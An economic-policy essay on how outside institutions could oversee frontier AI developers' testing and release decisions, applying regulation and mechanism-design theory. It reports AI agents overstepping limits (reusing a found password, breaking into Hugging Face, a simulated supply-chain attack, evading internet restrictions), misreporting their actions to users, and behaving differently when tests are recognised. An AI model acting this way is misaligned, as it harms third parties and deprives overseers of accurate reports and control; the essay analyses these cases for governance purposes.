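# Whether outside institutions can discipline an AI developer's internal decisions

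## What outsiders would need to know about a developer's decisions

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, constantly decide what to train their models for, how long to test them, whether to use them inside the company, and when to release them. Most proposals for governing AI try to influence those decisions from outside management, through regulators, auditors, courts, insurers, or boards with a mandate of their own. All of these institutions know less about the decisions than the company they oversee, a problem called information asymmetry. How badly this handicaps them depends on what they would need to know, which is easiest to see in a single decision.

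A developer plans to release a new AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, in three weeks. Late in testing, staff find that it sometimes acts beyond what its user authorised. For example, when told to repair one database, it finds a password in a file and uses it to log into a second database to finish the job. The developer can release on schedule, perhaps with closer monitoring. It can test for another month to learn how often this happens and under what conditions. Or it can retrain the model, which takes longer and may make it worse at something else.

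In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra when it was days or weeks from launch, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting. In internal tests, the model had continued tasks without asking permission, turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe, and misreported its actions to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". To check that judgement, an outsider would need to know, among other things, what the bar was, how far the model fell short of it and how the testers measured the gap.

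| What an outsider would need | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Test results, with the design of the tests and the number of attempts | The developer's evaluation staff; outside testers, for the tests they ran themselves |
| Training records: what the rewards favoured, and what changed since the last model | The training team, partly in logs that nobody has read through |
| The cost of delay | Executives, finance and sales staff; rivals, who know their own launch dates |
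| Staff opinion | Individual employees, who may not have told their managers |
| The model's real behaviour | Before release, whoever keeps the logs of its use inside the company; afterwards, customers as well |

Whether a developer should release on schedule can depend on small differences in the chance of an incident, the losses it would cause and the cost of delay. In an invented example, another month of work would cut the chance of a serious incident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The incident would cost the company $500 million and everybody else $5 billion, and the delay would cost the company $40 million. The extra month is worth 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million, to the company, which is less than the delay costs, so it releases. Counting everyone's losses, the month is worth 0.02 × $5.5 billion, or $110 million, and the company ought to wait. But if the extra work would lower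 the chance of an incident by only half a percentage point, the benefit to everyone falls to $27.5 million, and releasing on schedule becomes the better choice. An outsider might be able to estimate the $5 billion roughly, but the probabilities and the cost of delay have to come from inside the company, which may not know them.

### Concealed, dispersed and missing knowledge

Sometimes a developer withholds what it knows from outsiders. Economists study this problem through principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent (here a person or firm, not an AI system) who knows more about it. They distinguish hidden facts from hidden actions. The rate at which a model oversteps its authority is a hidden fact if the developer knows it and the regulator does not. How hard the developer's staff looked for failures is a hidden action. Even if the developer accurately reports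 a low failure rate, the regulator still cannot tell whether the testers chose hard cases or easy ones. The two problems therefore need different incentive schemes, one to encourage truthful reporting and the other to encourage real effort.

Outsiders can't see how much a delay would hurt a company, and the company has reason to misrepresent it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before the stock-market debut of its rival Anthropic, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position would be tempted to tell a regulator that a two-month delay is ruinous and to tell investors that it hardly matters.

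Other knowledge stays out of an overseer's reach even though nobody hides it, because it is scattered among many people and partly unspoken. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of such knowledge in an argument against central economic planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) grants that running an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one mind held all the relevant information, but argues that no mind ever does. Besides scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, people act on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. These circumstances change daily, and statistics omit them because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences.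 Hayek concluded that a planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who still needs some information about the rest of the economy, which Hayek thought prices supply.

Hayek argued that central planners cannot gather all the knowledge scattered across an economy. Managers of a large company face a similar problem, even before a regulator gets involved. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, applies this argument to software firms. Developers know how a program behaves in odd cases and where it fails silently, while managers know who will use it and under what rules. In one of his examples, a developer knows that a cache keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but thinks of this only as a technical trade-off, so the privacy question never comes up. When a developer does raise such a point, colleagues may trust the technical part and discount the rest. Inside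 the firm, no market price conveys this scattered knowledge. Gogoll therefore thinks principal-agent theory is a poor guide here, because knowledge can fail to reach the people making a decision even when everyone is willing to speak and listen. His argument is theoretical, though it draws on earlier studies of AI firms, and it doesn't measure how often knowledge gets lost in this way.

In the release decision, the engineer who saw the model reuse a password may have filed it as a minor fault, while someone in sales may know that a hospital plans to give the model wide access to its records. Neither knows what the other knows, and an inspector with the power to demand every document would find at most two unremarkable notes. Staff opinion is scattered too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported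 alarm about the gap between the models' power and human control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training halted. Neither company has a single staff view that it could give a regulator.

Oversight is easier in one respect for an AI company than for Hayek's economy, because the company can log much of what its systems do, whereas tramp steamers left no searchable record of their empty holds. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, described a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation brought together dispersed knowledge on a large scale, but only the developer could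 gather it, and OpenAI noted that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Some things are unknown even to the developer. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that when OpenAI shelved the model, it still had to find out why the model had got worse. OpenAI could not have given an outsider the reason that week.

Test results for GPT-6 Astra illustrate the same difficulty. In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used different, simulated scenarios and found that Astra did worse than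 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of AISI's runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol. AISI tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the models' behaviour. Its figures also count completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness.

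The two results can conflict even if neither body hid anything. A test measures behaviour only in the situations its designers chose, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) also points out, and before release nobody has a record of how a model treats customers.

### The company's aims and the model's

The release decision involves two kinds of optimisation. The company continually chooses what best serves its goals, which include revenue, reputation, safety and a lead over its rivals. The model is optimised for the objective the company trained it on, which can differ from those goals. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers adjust a model's behaviour by rewarding some outcomes over others, the score may capture only part of what the researchers want. For example, a developer that rewards finished tasks may get a model that uses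 somebody else's password to finish them. Mint reports that Jain described the difficulty to the Journal as a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up at the first obstacle.

An overseer has to distinguish the company's decisions from the model's behaviour, because a fine or a lawsuit changes the company's incentives but doesn't affect the model until the company retrains, restricts or withdraws it. The company also has to oversee its model, much as a regulator oversees the company. When GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done, OpenAI faced a clear case of hidden action. Close monitoring helps, but with a delay. In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training got round the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's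 *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A regulator who depends on the company's reports will learn of such incidents even later.

This incident happened inside the company, with a model that was not headed for release to customers. Internal deployment, the use of a model within the company that built it, carries its own risks. In Daily Sabah's account, an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An institution that monitors only releases would miss an incident like this.

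### From knowledge to a changed decision

The institutions that might step in have different powers. A regulator is a public body that can set rules for a company and penalise breaches. An auditor independently checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public does not see, but somebody else has to act on its report. A board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, which gives it more direct power over a release than most regulators have. The board is legally part of the company and is external only in that it stands apart from management and has its own mandate. Even that separation weakens when executives sit on the board or decide what it sees.

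For any of these bodies to discipline the release decision, it must learn the relevant facts in time, judge them against some standard, and impose a consequence or credibly threaten one. The company must also change its decision as a result, since it could instead accept a penalty and carry on. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes governing in related terms, as setting rules, enforcing them, resolving disputes about them and holding violators to account, often through incentives rather than bans.

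Outside discipline can fail at any of these steps. The regulator may not hear about the borrowed password until week four, or it may hear in week one but have no standard for how many such incidents are too many. An auditor may know both how often they happen and what the standard is, but write a report that nobody has to answer. In the invented example above, the company saves $40 million by releasing on schedule and expects to lose $10 million, for a net gain of $30 million. A penalty with an expected cost below $30 million would therefore not change its decision. A larger penalty might only lead the company to keep the model for internal use or write an easier test.

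AISI examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release and judged that the model had failed to follow the evaluation's instructions. AISI had learned about the model and judged it, but the decision to release remained with OpenAI, which went ahead. With GPT-6.1, test results did have a consequence and the decision changed, but both the tests and the bar were OpenAI's own. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes restrain itself at a real commercial cost, but it is little evidence about whether an outsider could have made OpenAI do so.

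### Whether ignorance rules out legislation

Some critics take Hayek's argument as a reason not to legislate on AI at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that a legislature would need two kinds of knowledge to write a good rule. The first is the science, which is hard to get and which lawmakers would largely have to get from the industry they mean to regulate. The second is the circumstances, habits and risk tolerance of everyone the rule affects. He thinks a legislature cannot learn these even in principle, because people often do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. He gives his own fire insurance as an example. Neither he nor anyone else knew how much cover was right for him until he bought a house and had to decide. He argues that more data will not help, and that a statute turns a temporary guess into a rule that punishes deviation. He would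 leave AI mostly to the common law, the general principles on harm, fraud and contract that judges adapt case by case.

The argument is strong against a statute that tries to make the developer's decision for it. A law that set a ninety-day testing period for every model would be wrong for nearly all of them. But Dickinson measures legislation against a very demanding standard, the fine-grained rule that maximises welfare, and an overseer can aim lower. Hayek thought the most significant fact about prices was how little each participant needs to know to act correctly, and he allowed that chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. How often a model oversteps its authority under stated conditions is closer to scientific knowledge than to the shipper's knowledge. Dickinson's examples of bad legislation also come largely from deep fakes, manipulative web design and data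 sharing, where millions of people want different things. Frontier models come from a handful of firms, which Ball gives as a reason the law can observe their development fairly easily. The courts that Dickinson prefers also face the problem of limited knowledge, because a judge deciding whether a developer tested with reasonable care must try to uncover a hidden action, usually after the harm has happened.

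An overseer can also leave the knowledge with the company and require the company to argue from it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes this, on the model of nuclear power and aviation. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An independent reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator decides. The developer chooses the methods, so the scheme draws on its expertise, and everyone assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. For the model that borrowed a password, the reviewer would need to know the failure rate, the design of the test and the access that customers will give the model, but not everything the engineers know. The reviewer would also need enough skill to notice what the developer left out.

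This reply helps most with dispersed knowledge, because it gives the company a reason to collect what its staff know. It helps less with concealment, since the developer still selects the evidence, and least with missing knowledge. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A legislature can still decide whether the developer may release such a system unless someone shows it is dangerous, or must first show that it is safe.

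## What an overseer with less information can still achieve

A safety case makes the developer argue from what it knows. Economists have studied another way to use a company's knowledge, which is to offer the company choices and learn from the one it takes. They began with monopolies such as electricity companies. A regulator that sets such a company's prices needs to know its costs, but the company gains by exaggerating them. In Baron and Myerson's solution, from *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), the regulator announces in advance how the company's price and subsidy will depend on the cost the company reports. The regulator sets these terms so that the company never loses money by taking part and never gains by misreporting.

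The regulator has to pay for this honesty. A company with low costs could claim high ones, so the terms must leave it at least as well off as lying would. Economists call the gain the company gets this way an information rent. A numerical example shows how large the rent is and what the regulator gives up to keep it small.

### A menu of testing times

Suppose that testing a new AI model for q weeks is worth 20q − q²/2 to society, in millions of dollars. Testing finds the most in the early weeks, and the value of a further week, 20 − q, falls to zero by week 20. Testing costs the developer either $4 million or $8 million a week, mostly in delayed sales. Both costs are equally likely, and only the developer knows the true one. The regulator can pay for testing, but the developer can refuse any offer that would lose it money. The regulator wants to maximize the value of testing minus what it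 pays.

If the regulator knew the developer's costs, it would ask for testing up to the point where another week is worth only what it costs. For a low-cost developer, whose testing costs $4 million a week, that means 20 − q = 4, or 16 weeks. Those weeks are worth 320 − 128 = $192 million, which leaves $128 million after paying the developer's costs of $64 million. For a high-cost developer, whose testing costs $8 million a week, 20 − q = 8 gives 12 weeks, worth 240 − 72 = $168 million. Paying costs of $96 million leaves $72 million. The average of the two remainders is $100 million.

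A regulator that doesn't know the cost can't simply offer these two deals. A low-cost developer would claim to have high costs, spend $48 million on 12 weeks of testing and collect $96 million. To get 16 weeks of testing from it, the regulator has to let it earn as much by telling the truth as it would by lying. Lying earns it $4 million, the gap between the two weekly costs, for every week in the deal meant for high-cost developers, so shortening that deal reduces the rent.

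Let h be the number of weeks in the high-cost deal. The regulator pays 8h for it. The low-cost developer still tests for 16 weeks, and receives its costs of 64 plus a rent of 4h. On average the regulator nets

½ × (192 − 64 − 4h) + ½ × (20h − h²/2 − 8h) = 64 + 4h − h²/4,

which is largest at h = 8. The best menu therefore offers $96 million for 16 weeks or $64 million for 8 weeks. A low-cost developer makes $32 million either way, so it has no reason to lie, and a dollar more for the long test would settle the matter. A high-cost developer breaks even on the short test and would lose $32 million on the long one. The regulator nets 192 − 96 = $96 million from the first and 128 − 64 = $64 million from the second, or $80 million on average.

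| What the regulator offers | Weeks tested (low cost / high cost) | Average net value, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| A tailored deal, knowing the cost | 16 / 12 | 100 |
| 16 weeks for $96m, or 8 weeks for $64m | 16 / 8 | 80 |
| 16 weeks for $112m, or 12 weeks for $96m | 16 / 12 | 76 |
| 12 weeks for $96m only | 12 / 12 | 72 |
| 16 weeks for $64m only | 16 / 0 | 64 |

The regulator loses an average of $20 million by not knowing the developer's weekly cost. Of this, $16 million is rent, because the regulator pays a rent of $32 million half the time. The other $4 million is lost because a high-cost developer tests for 8 weeks rather than 12, which lowers the net value from $72 million to $64 million half the time. An audit that perfectly revealed the weekly cost before the regulator made its offer would therefore be worth at most $20 million per model. An audit that also revealed how dangerous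 the model was could be worth far more, because it would change the value of the testing.

The ceiling also depends on how much the regulator minds paying rent, which is a transfer and not a waste. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) describes two ways of treating this. In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator cares more about consumers than about shareholders. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, who developed the other main model in 1986, treat the two equally but count the harm that taxes do to the economy, which Laffont later put at roughly 30 cents per dollar raised in developed countries. The testing example is an extreme version of the first approach, because the regulator gives the developer's profit no weight. If it gave profit full weight and taxes did no harm, it would ask for the ideal 16 and 12 weeks, willingly pay the rent,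 and have no use for an audit of costs.

Laffont and Tirole also dealt with hidden effort. Baron and Myerson took the company's cost as fixed, but a company can usually lower its costs by trying harder, and the regulator sees only the final bill. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the research behind his Nobel prize, describes the regulator's dilemma. If the regulator reimburses the whole bill, managers have no reason to save, but if it pays a fixed price, they save as much as they should and efficient companies keep large rents. In Laffont and Tirole's solution, each company announces the cost it expects and receives a lump sum plus a share of any overrun. The most efficient companies choose a fixed price and bear every overrun themselves. The others get part of their overruns back, so they try less hard than would be ideal.

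The testing menu has the same pattern. The low-cost developer tests for exactly as long as it should, while the high-cost developer stops four weeks early. Asking the high-cost developer for the full 12 weeks would raise the rent of every low-cost developer, and the regulator would net 76 instead of 80. Somebody who looked only at the high-cost developer would miss this and think the regulator had been too lenient.

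There is some evidence that regulation works roughly as this theory predicts, though it comes from industries where a regulator can count the output, such as phone calls or bus journeys. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites studies of American telephone companies, which on average charged less and earned more under price caps than under rules that reimbursed their costs. It warns that efficient companies may have chosen the caps, which would exaggerate the effect. Some American regulators have let companies choose between the two schemes, and a study of French public transport concluded that offering operators such a choice would raise welfare significantly.

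### What could stand in for the payment

Few governments would want to pay the world's best-funded technology companies to test their own products, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that regulators seldom have legal power to subsidise or tax the companies they oversee. A regulator could instead reward longer testing with lighter reporting duties, faster review of the next model, a legal limit on damages, or something else developers value. In the example, these benefits would have to be worth $96 million to a developer that tests for 16 weeks and $64 million to one that tests for 8 weeks.

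Such substitutes are clumsier than money. A payment has the same value for every developer, but a limit on damages is worth most to the developer that expects to be sued, which may be the one with the most dangerous model. The regulator would have to guess what the limit is worth to each developer, and people harmed by the model would lose any compensation above it. If the regulator offers lighter reporting in exchange for longer testing, it gives up information when it already has too little.

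If the regulator has nothing to offer, it can't use a menu, because every developer will choose the shortest test. It has to set a single rule for everyone. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied Baron and Myerson's problem without payments and found conditions under which a simple cap on the monopolist's price is the best policy. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, ruled out subsidies but allowed taxes. They found that, under some simple conditions, the regulator should leave prices below a benchmark untaxed and tax higher prices at increasing rates. For testing, the counterpart of the price cap would be a minimum test length, and the counterpart of the tax would be a charge that rises the further a developer falls short of that minimum.

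A minimum testing requirement can work well when the regulator has the power to enforce it. Suppose the regulator orders every developer to test for 14 weeks, pays them nothing, and counts their costs as a loss to society. Fourteen weeks of testing are worth $182 million and cost either $56 million or $112 million, depending on the developer, so the average net benefit is $98 million. Tailoring the test to each developer would give $100 million on the same measure, so the regulator's lack of information costs only $2 million in this example.

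The difference is that the developer now bears up to $112 million without compensation, so it will look for ways to avoid this, such as launching first in another country or keeping the model for internal use. A regulator that can block those options needs much less of the developer's private knowledge than one that must win the developer's consent.

### Checking only some of the claims

Regulators can also pay to find out the truth, and they needn't do it every time. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a company that knows what its project has earned and an investor who can find out only through an audit, which the company pays for. Without an audit, the company will pay the smallest amount that the contract allows for any unaudited result, so the contract might as well set one fixed payment for all of them. An audit is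 worthwhile only when the company says it has earned too little to make that payment. The resulting contract is an ordinary loan, with a fixed repayment and an investigation on default. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, since the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim for.

In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, Baron and Besanko (1984) study a regulator that audits a monopoly when it reports high costs, and orders a refund if the costs turn out lower than the report implied. In the testing example, the regulator could return to the two ideal deals, $64 million for 16 weeks and $96 million for 12, and audit every developer that claims high costs. If the audit always exposes a false claim and the regulator takes the money back, low-cost developers gain nothing by lying. Only the half of developers with genuinely high costs are then audited, so the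 regulator nets an average of $100 million minus half the cost of an audit. This is better than the menu's $80 million if an audit costs less than $40 million.

Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than audits that are certain to happen. A low-cost developer gains $48 million by lying about its costs. If a developer caught lying must return this gain and pay a further $48 million, a 50% chance of an audit is enough to remove the expected gain from lying, and the regulator audits only a quarter of all models. A heavier fine would allow even fewer audits, provided the company could pay it. Townsend noted that bank examiners and tax authorities already choose some of their targets at random.

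For AI developers, this suggests that a regulator should impose a demanding duty by default and check any developer that asks for less. A developer that says its model is too weak to need a long test is in the same position as the company that says it can't repay its loan. If the regulator tries to tailor its demands but never checks such claims, every developer will ask for the lightest treatment.

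However, Townsend assumed that an audit reveals the truth without error. An auditor might come close to that when checking a developer's testing budget. The cost of a month's delay is harder to verify, because most of it is lost sign-ups, which no ledger records. Claims that a model is safe are harder still. Two competent testers examined GPT-6 Astra and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was better behaved than the previous model. An auditor who could reach either conclusion will punish some honest developers and clear some dishonest ones.

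### Getting what the regulator measures

In the testing menu, the regulator pays for weeks of testing, but it wants a serious search for faults, which is much harder to observe than the number of weeks. Suppose a week of easy tests costs the developer $1 million and a week of hard tests costs $4 million. The developer would choose the 16-week option and run easy tests for $16 million. It would collect $96 million and make a profit of $80 million instead of the $32 million the regulator intended, and the regulator would learn very little from the tests.

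Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general analysis of this problem in 1991. When a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary, which at least doesn't draw effort away from the unmeasured tasks, or to find a way to measure them.

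Laffont and Tirole found something similar for regulated companies. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a company paid a fixed price may save money by lowering quality that the regulator can't verify. The regulator can reward the company for its volume of sales and still press it to cut costs if buyers can judge quality before they buy. If they discover the quality only afterwards, rewarding sales doesn't work, and a regulator that cares about quality should press less hard on costs. Buyers mostly discover the quality of frontier models afterwards. A hospital, for example, learns how an AI agent handles stray passwords after installing it, and the people whose records leak may never have bought anything from the developer.

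The same danger arises when a regulator rewards a good score on a safety test. Astra scored perfectly on OpenAI's own test of staying within scope, but not in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained the model to pass its own test. But if a regulator had granted lighter duties for that result, every developer would have had a reason to train for the test, and the score would have become less informative as they did. Changing the tests and keeping them secret helps, but then developers can't know in advance what they have to do to earn the reward, which weakens the incentive.

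### Charges or limits

A regulator that can't see a developer's costs still has to choose between setting a price and setting a quantity. It could charge developers for the harm they do, or reward them for each week of testing, and let them decide how long to test. Or it could require a specific number of weeks of testing. Economists often prefer the price, because the developer then decides using knowledge that the regulator lacks.

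Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that this preference isn't always right. According to the summary of his result in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), limits on quantity work better when the cost of doing a little more stays relatively flat, because a small mistake in the price then leads to a large mistake in how much companies do. The testing example is an extreme case, because each developer's weekly cost never changes. Suppose the regulator offers $6 million a week, the average of the two costs. A low-cost developer will test for as long as the regulator pays, and a high-cost developer won't test at all. Even if the regulator stops paying after 16 weeks, the average value of testing, net of the developer's costs, is $64 million, compared with $98 million if the regulator orders every developer to test for 14 weeks.

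The answer reverses if costs rise steeply and each week of testing is equally valuable. Suppose every week is worth $12 million, and the weekly cost starts at $4 million for a low-cost developer or $8 million for a high-cost one and climbs by $1 million a week. A reward of $12 million a week leads the low-cost developer to stop after eight weeks and the high-cost developer after four, the right length for each. An order to test for six weeks would be too short for the low-cost developer and too long for the high-cost one.

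Which case better describes frontier AI probably depends on the type of harm. For common faults, such as an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file, a little more testing prevents a little more damage, and a charge per incident lets each developer decide how much to test. Where a model might help somebody carry out a catastrophic attack, damage could rise very sharply once access passes some point. Setting the charge too low could then be disastrous, which is a reason to limit access directly.

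### Taxing harm when beliefs differ

The companies in Weitzman's model know their own costs. In a preprint, Guerreiro and colleagues model a different obstacle, an honest disagreement between the developer and the regulator about how much harm a new algorithm will do. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once or try it first on a limited group, which they call beta testing. A larger group is more likely to reveal the harm but also exposes more people to it. After seeing the results, the developer releases the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it.

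Suppose each extra user imposes an expected harm h on each of the N people in society. The developer suffers only χh, where χ is between zero and one in the cases Guerreiro and colleagues consider. It will release the algorithm if a user's payment exceeds χh, although society gains only if the benefit exceeds (N + χ)h. The developer therefore releases too often and, when it tests, tests on too many people. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer is more optimistic than everybody else, so it underestimates h.

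The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the regulator and the developer hold the same beliefs, a tax on actual harm leads the developer to do what is best for society. But an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. If it is certain that its algorithm is harmless, it will release it at any tax rate.

In the release decision from the previous section, an extra month of work costs the company $40 million and cuts the chance of an incident by two percentage points. If the law makes the company pay everyone's losses, it stands to lose $5.5 billion in an incident, and a company with accurate beliefs will value the extra month at $110 million and wait. But a company that thinks the month would cut the risk by only half a point will value it at $27.5 million and release on time. To make that company wait, the law would have to expose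 it to a loss of more than $8 billion. Facing the same loss, a company with accurate beliefs would wait even when waiting cost $150 million, which is more than the month is worth to everyone together. The regulator can't pick the right charge without knowing which kind of company it is dealing with.

Charging for expected harm in advance solves part of the problem, because the developer pays according to the regulator's estimate rather than its own. But the developer still underestimates its own share of the harm. In the second period, the right tax per user is N times the regulator's estimate of h, plus χ times the gap between the regulator's estimate and the developer's. The tax on the earlier test needs a further correction, because an optimistic developer also expects too much from the later release. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they will pretend to be pessimists,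 because pessimists pay less. If it sets one tax rate for all developers, most will run tests of the wrong size.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit how many people a developer may test an algorithm on and, once it has the results, either allow a general release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and bears less of the harm, so each would like to test on more people than the limit allows, and all of them test on exactly the permitted number. The decision about release rests on results that both sides can see. In the model, this produces the best outcome for society, even when developers are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. A tax could achieve the same thing only by confiscating the revenue of any developer that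 strayed from the prescribed numbers, which amounts to a limit.

This result depends on beliefs being private as well as different. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Joshua Gans, studying how regulation steers innovation between technologies, found that taxes set in advance can work perfectly well. Guerreiro and colleagues also measure welfare by the regulator's own beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, its limits will enforce that mistake, and an optimistic developer that is right could prove it only through a test whose size the regulator chose.

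Developers do sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. They say that when they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a company would do this. The episode supports their account of why developers run such tests, but it can't show whether the test was the right size for everyone else, which is what they expect developers to get wrong.

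Their account of the test fits frontier AI less well. They assume that harm during the test grows with the number of users, so a small group means little danger. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that involved no customers. A regulator that counted only users would have treated that evaluation as harmless. Regulators would need to limit both how many people can use a model during a test and what the model can reach, such as networks and passwords.

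### Which assumptions fail for frontier AI

The menu and the staged release rest on different assumptions, and both sets are hard to satisfy in frontier AI. To draw up the menu, the regulator had to know that a week of testing costs either $4 million or $8 million. If the high cost were $10 million instead, the short test would cost a high-cost developer $80 million. The developer would refuse the $64 million on offer and do no testing, and the regulator's average would fall from 80 to 48. The odds of each cost matter just as much. If the regulator believed that three developers in four had low costs, the same calculation would set the short test at zero weeks, because requiring any testing from high-cost developers would cost too much in rent.

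The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that economists have narrowed this uncertainty for telephone networks with engineering models of what the equipment should cost. It also cites a finding that a menu of two simple contracts can capture at least three-quarters of the gain from the ideal menu, though only under particular assumptions about how costs vary. No engineering model can estimate what a month's delay costs an AI developer, because that depends on rivals' launch dates and investors' moods, and may change within a week. Comparing developers with one another would help somewhat, but there are only a few of them, and they all have strong reason to make the same complaint about delay. The regulator also has to know what testing is worth. The formula 20q − q²/2 assumes a value for it, but nobody has measured that value for a frontier model.

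The menu also works only if developers believe that the regulator will keep its word. If a developer returns with a second model, the regulator may be free to change its terms. A developer that chose 16 weeks the first time has revealed its low costs, so the regulator will now offer it $64 million for 16 weeks, which only covers those costs. Had it chosen the short test, the regulator would have taken it for a high-cost developer and offered $96 million for 12 weeks, which would give it a profit of $48 million. It would therefore want another $48 million to choose the long test the first time, which raises the price of that test to $144 million. At that price a high-cost developer would also take the long test, make $16 million, and turn down the next offer, so the menu would no longer separate the two types of developer. Laffont and Tirole analysed this problem in 1988 and 1990. Tirole had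 already modelled a related problem, in which a company invests too little in lowering its costs because it expects the regulator to take the savings. Similarly, if an AI developer built cheaper and faster testing tools, the regulator might respond by demanding more testing.

Promises of this kind are hard to keep in frontier AI. Governments change, and a new one may not honour the old one's terms. Developers also return to the regulator very often. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. A statute that fixed the menu for some years would make the promise more credible, but its numbers could be out of date within months.

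A proposal that relies on the developer to report its risk also assumes that the developer knows the risk, which is a stronger assumption still. A company can have a fair idea of what a delay would cost and a very poor idea of what its model might do. No payment could have got OpenAI to explain GPT-6.1's decline before it had an explanation. Guerreiro and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the long-term risks are "probably hard to precisely imagine and model". Altman concluded that OpenAI should deal with the risks by releasing products and learning from them. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that developers can learn this way, but they would have the regulator decide how many people are exposed to a product while the developer learns.

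They expect charges after the event to work well where developers know much more than the regulator, disagree with it only a little and can afford to pay for the damage, so they don't claim that limits are always better. A coding agent's everyday mistakes, which the developer can count in its logs, may meet these conditions. But a new ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computer systems doesn't, because the developer and the regulator are both guessing and both can learn something from a test.

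A staged release is useful only if the developer can withdraw the model afterwards. It can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have been published or stolen. For a release that nobody can reverse, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule reduces to a single decision made beforehand. The regulator should allow the release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, given what it knows at that point.

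## Whether market prices restrain AI agents and their owners

Market prices adjust without anyone estimating the harm, which a regulator has to do before setting a charge or a limit. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Its price rises, and tens of thousands of firms use less of it or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to, because they should use less of it in either case.

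An AI developer responds to prices in the same way. If chips or electricity become more expensive, it will drop its least promising experiments without having to learn why prices rose. But a firm saves tin because it has to pay for tin. When an AI agent logs into a stranger's database, the stranger bears the harm, and no price reflects that harm unless a court later makes the developer pay for it.

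### Prices outside the company, orders inside it

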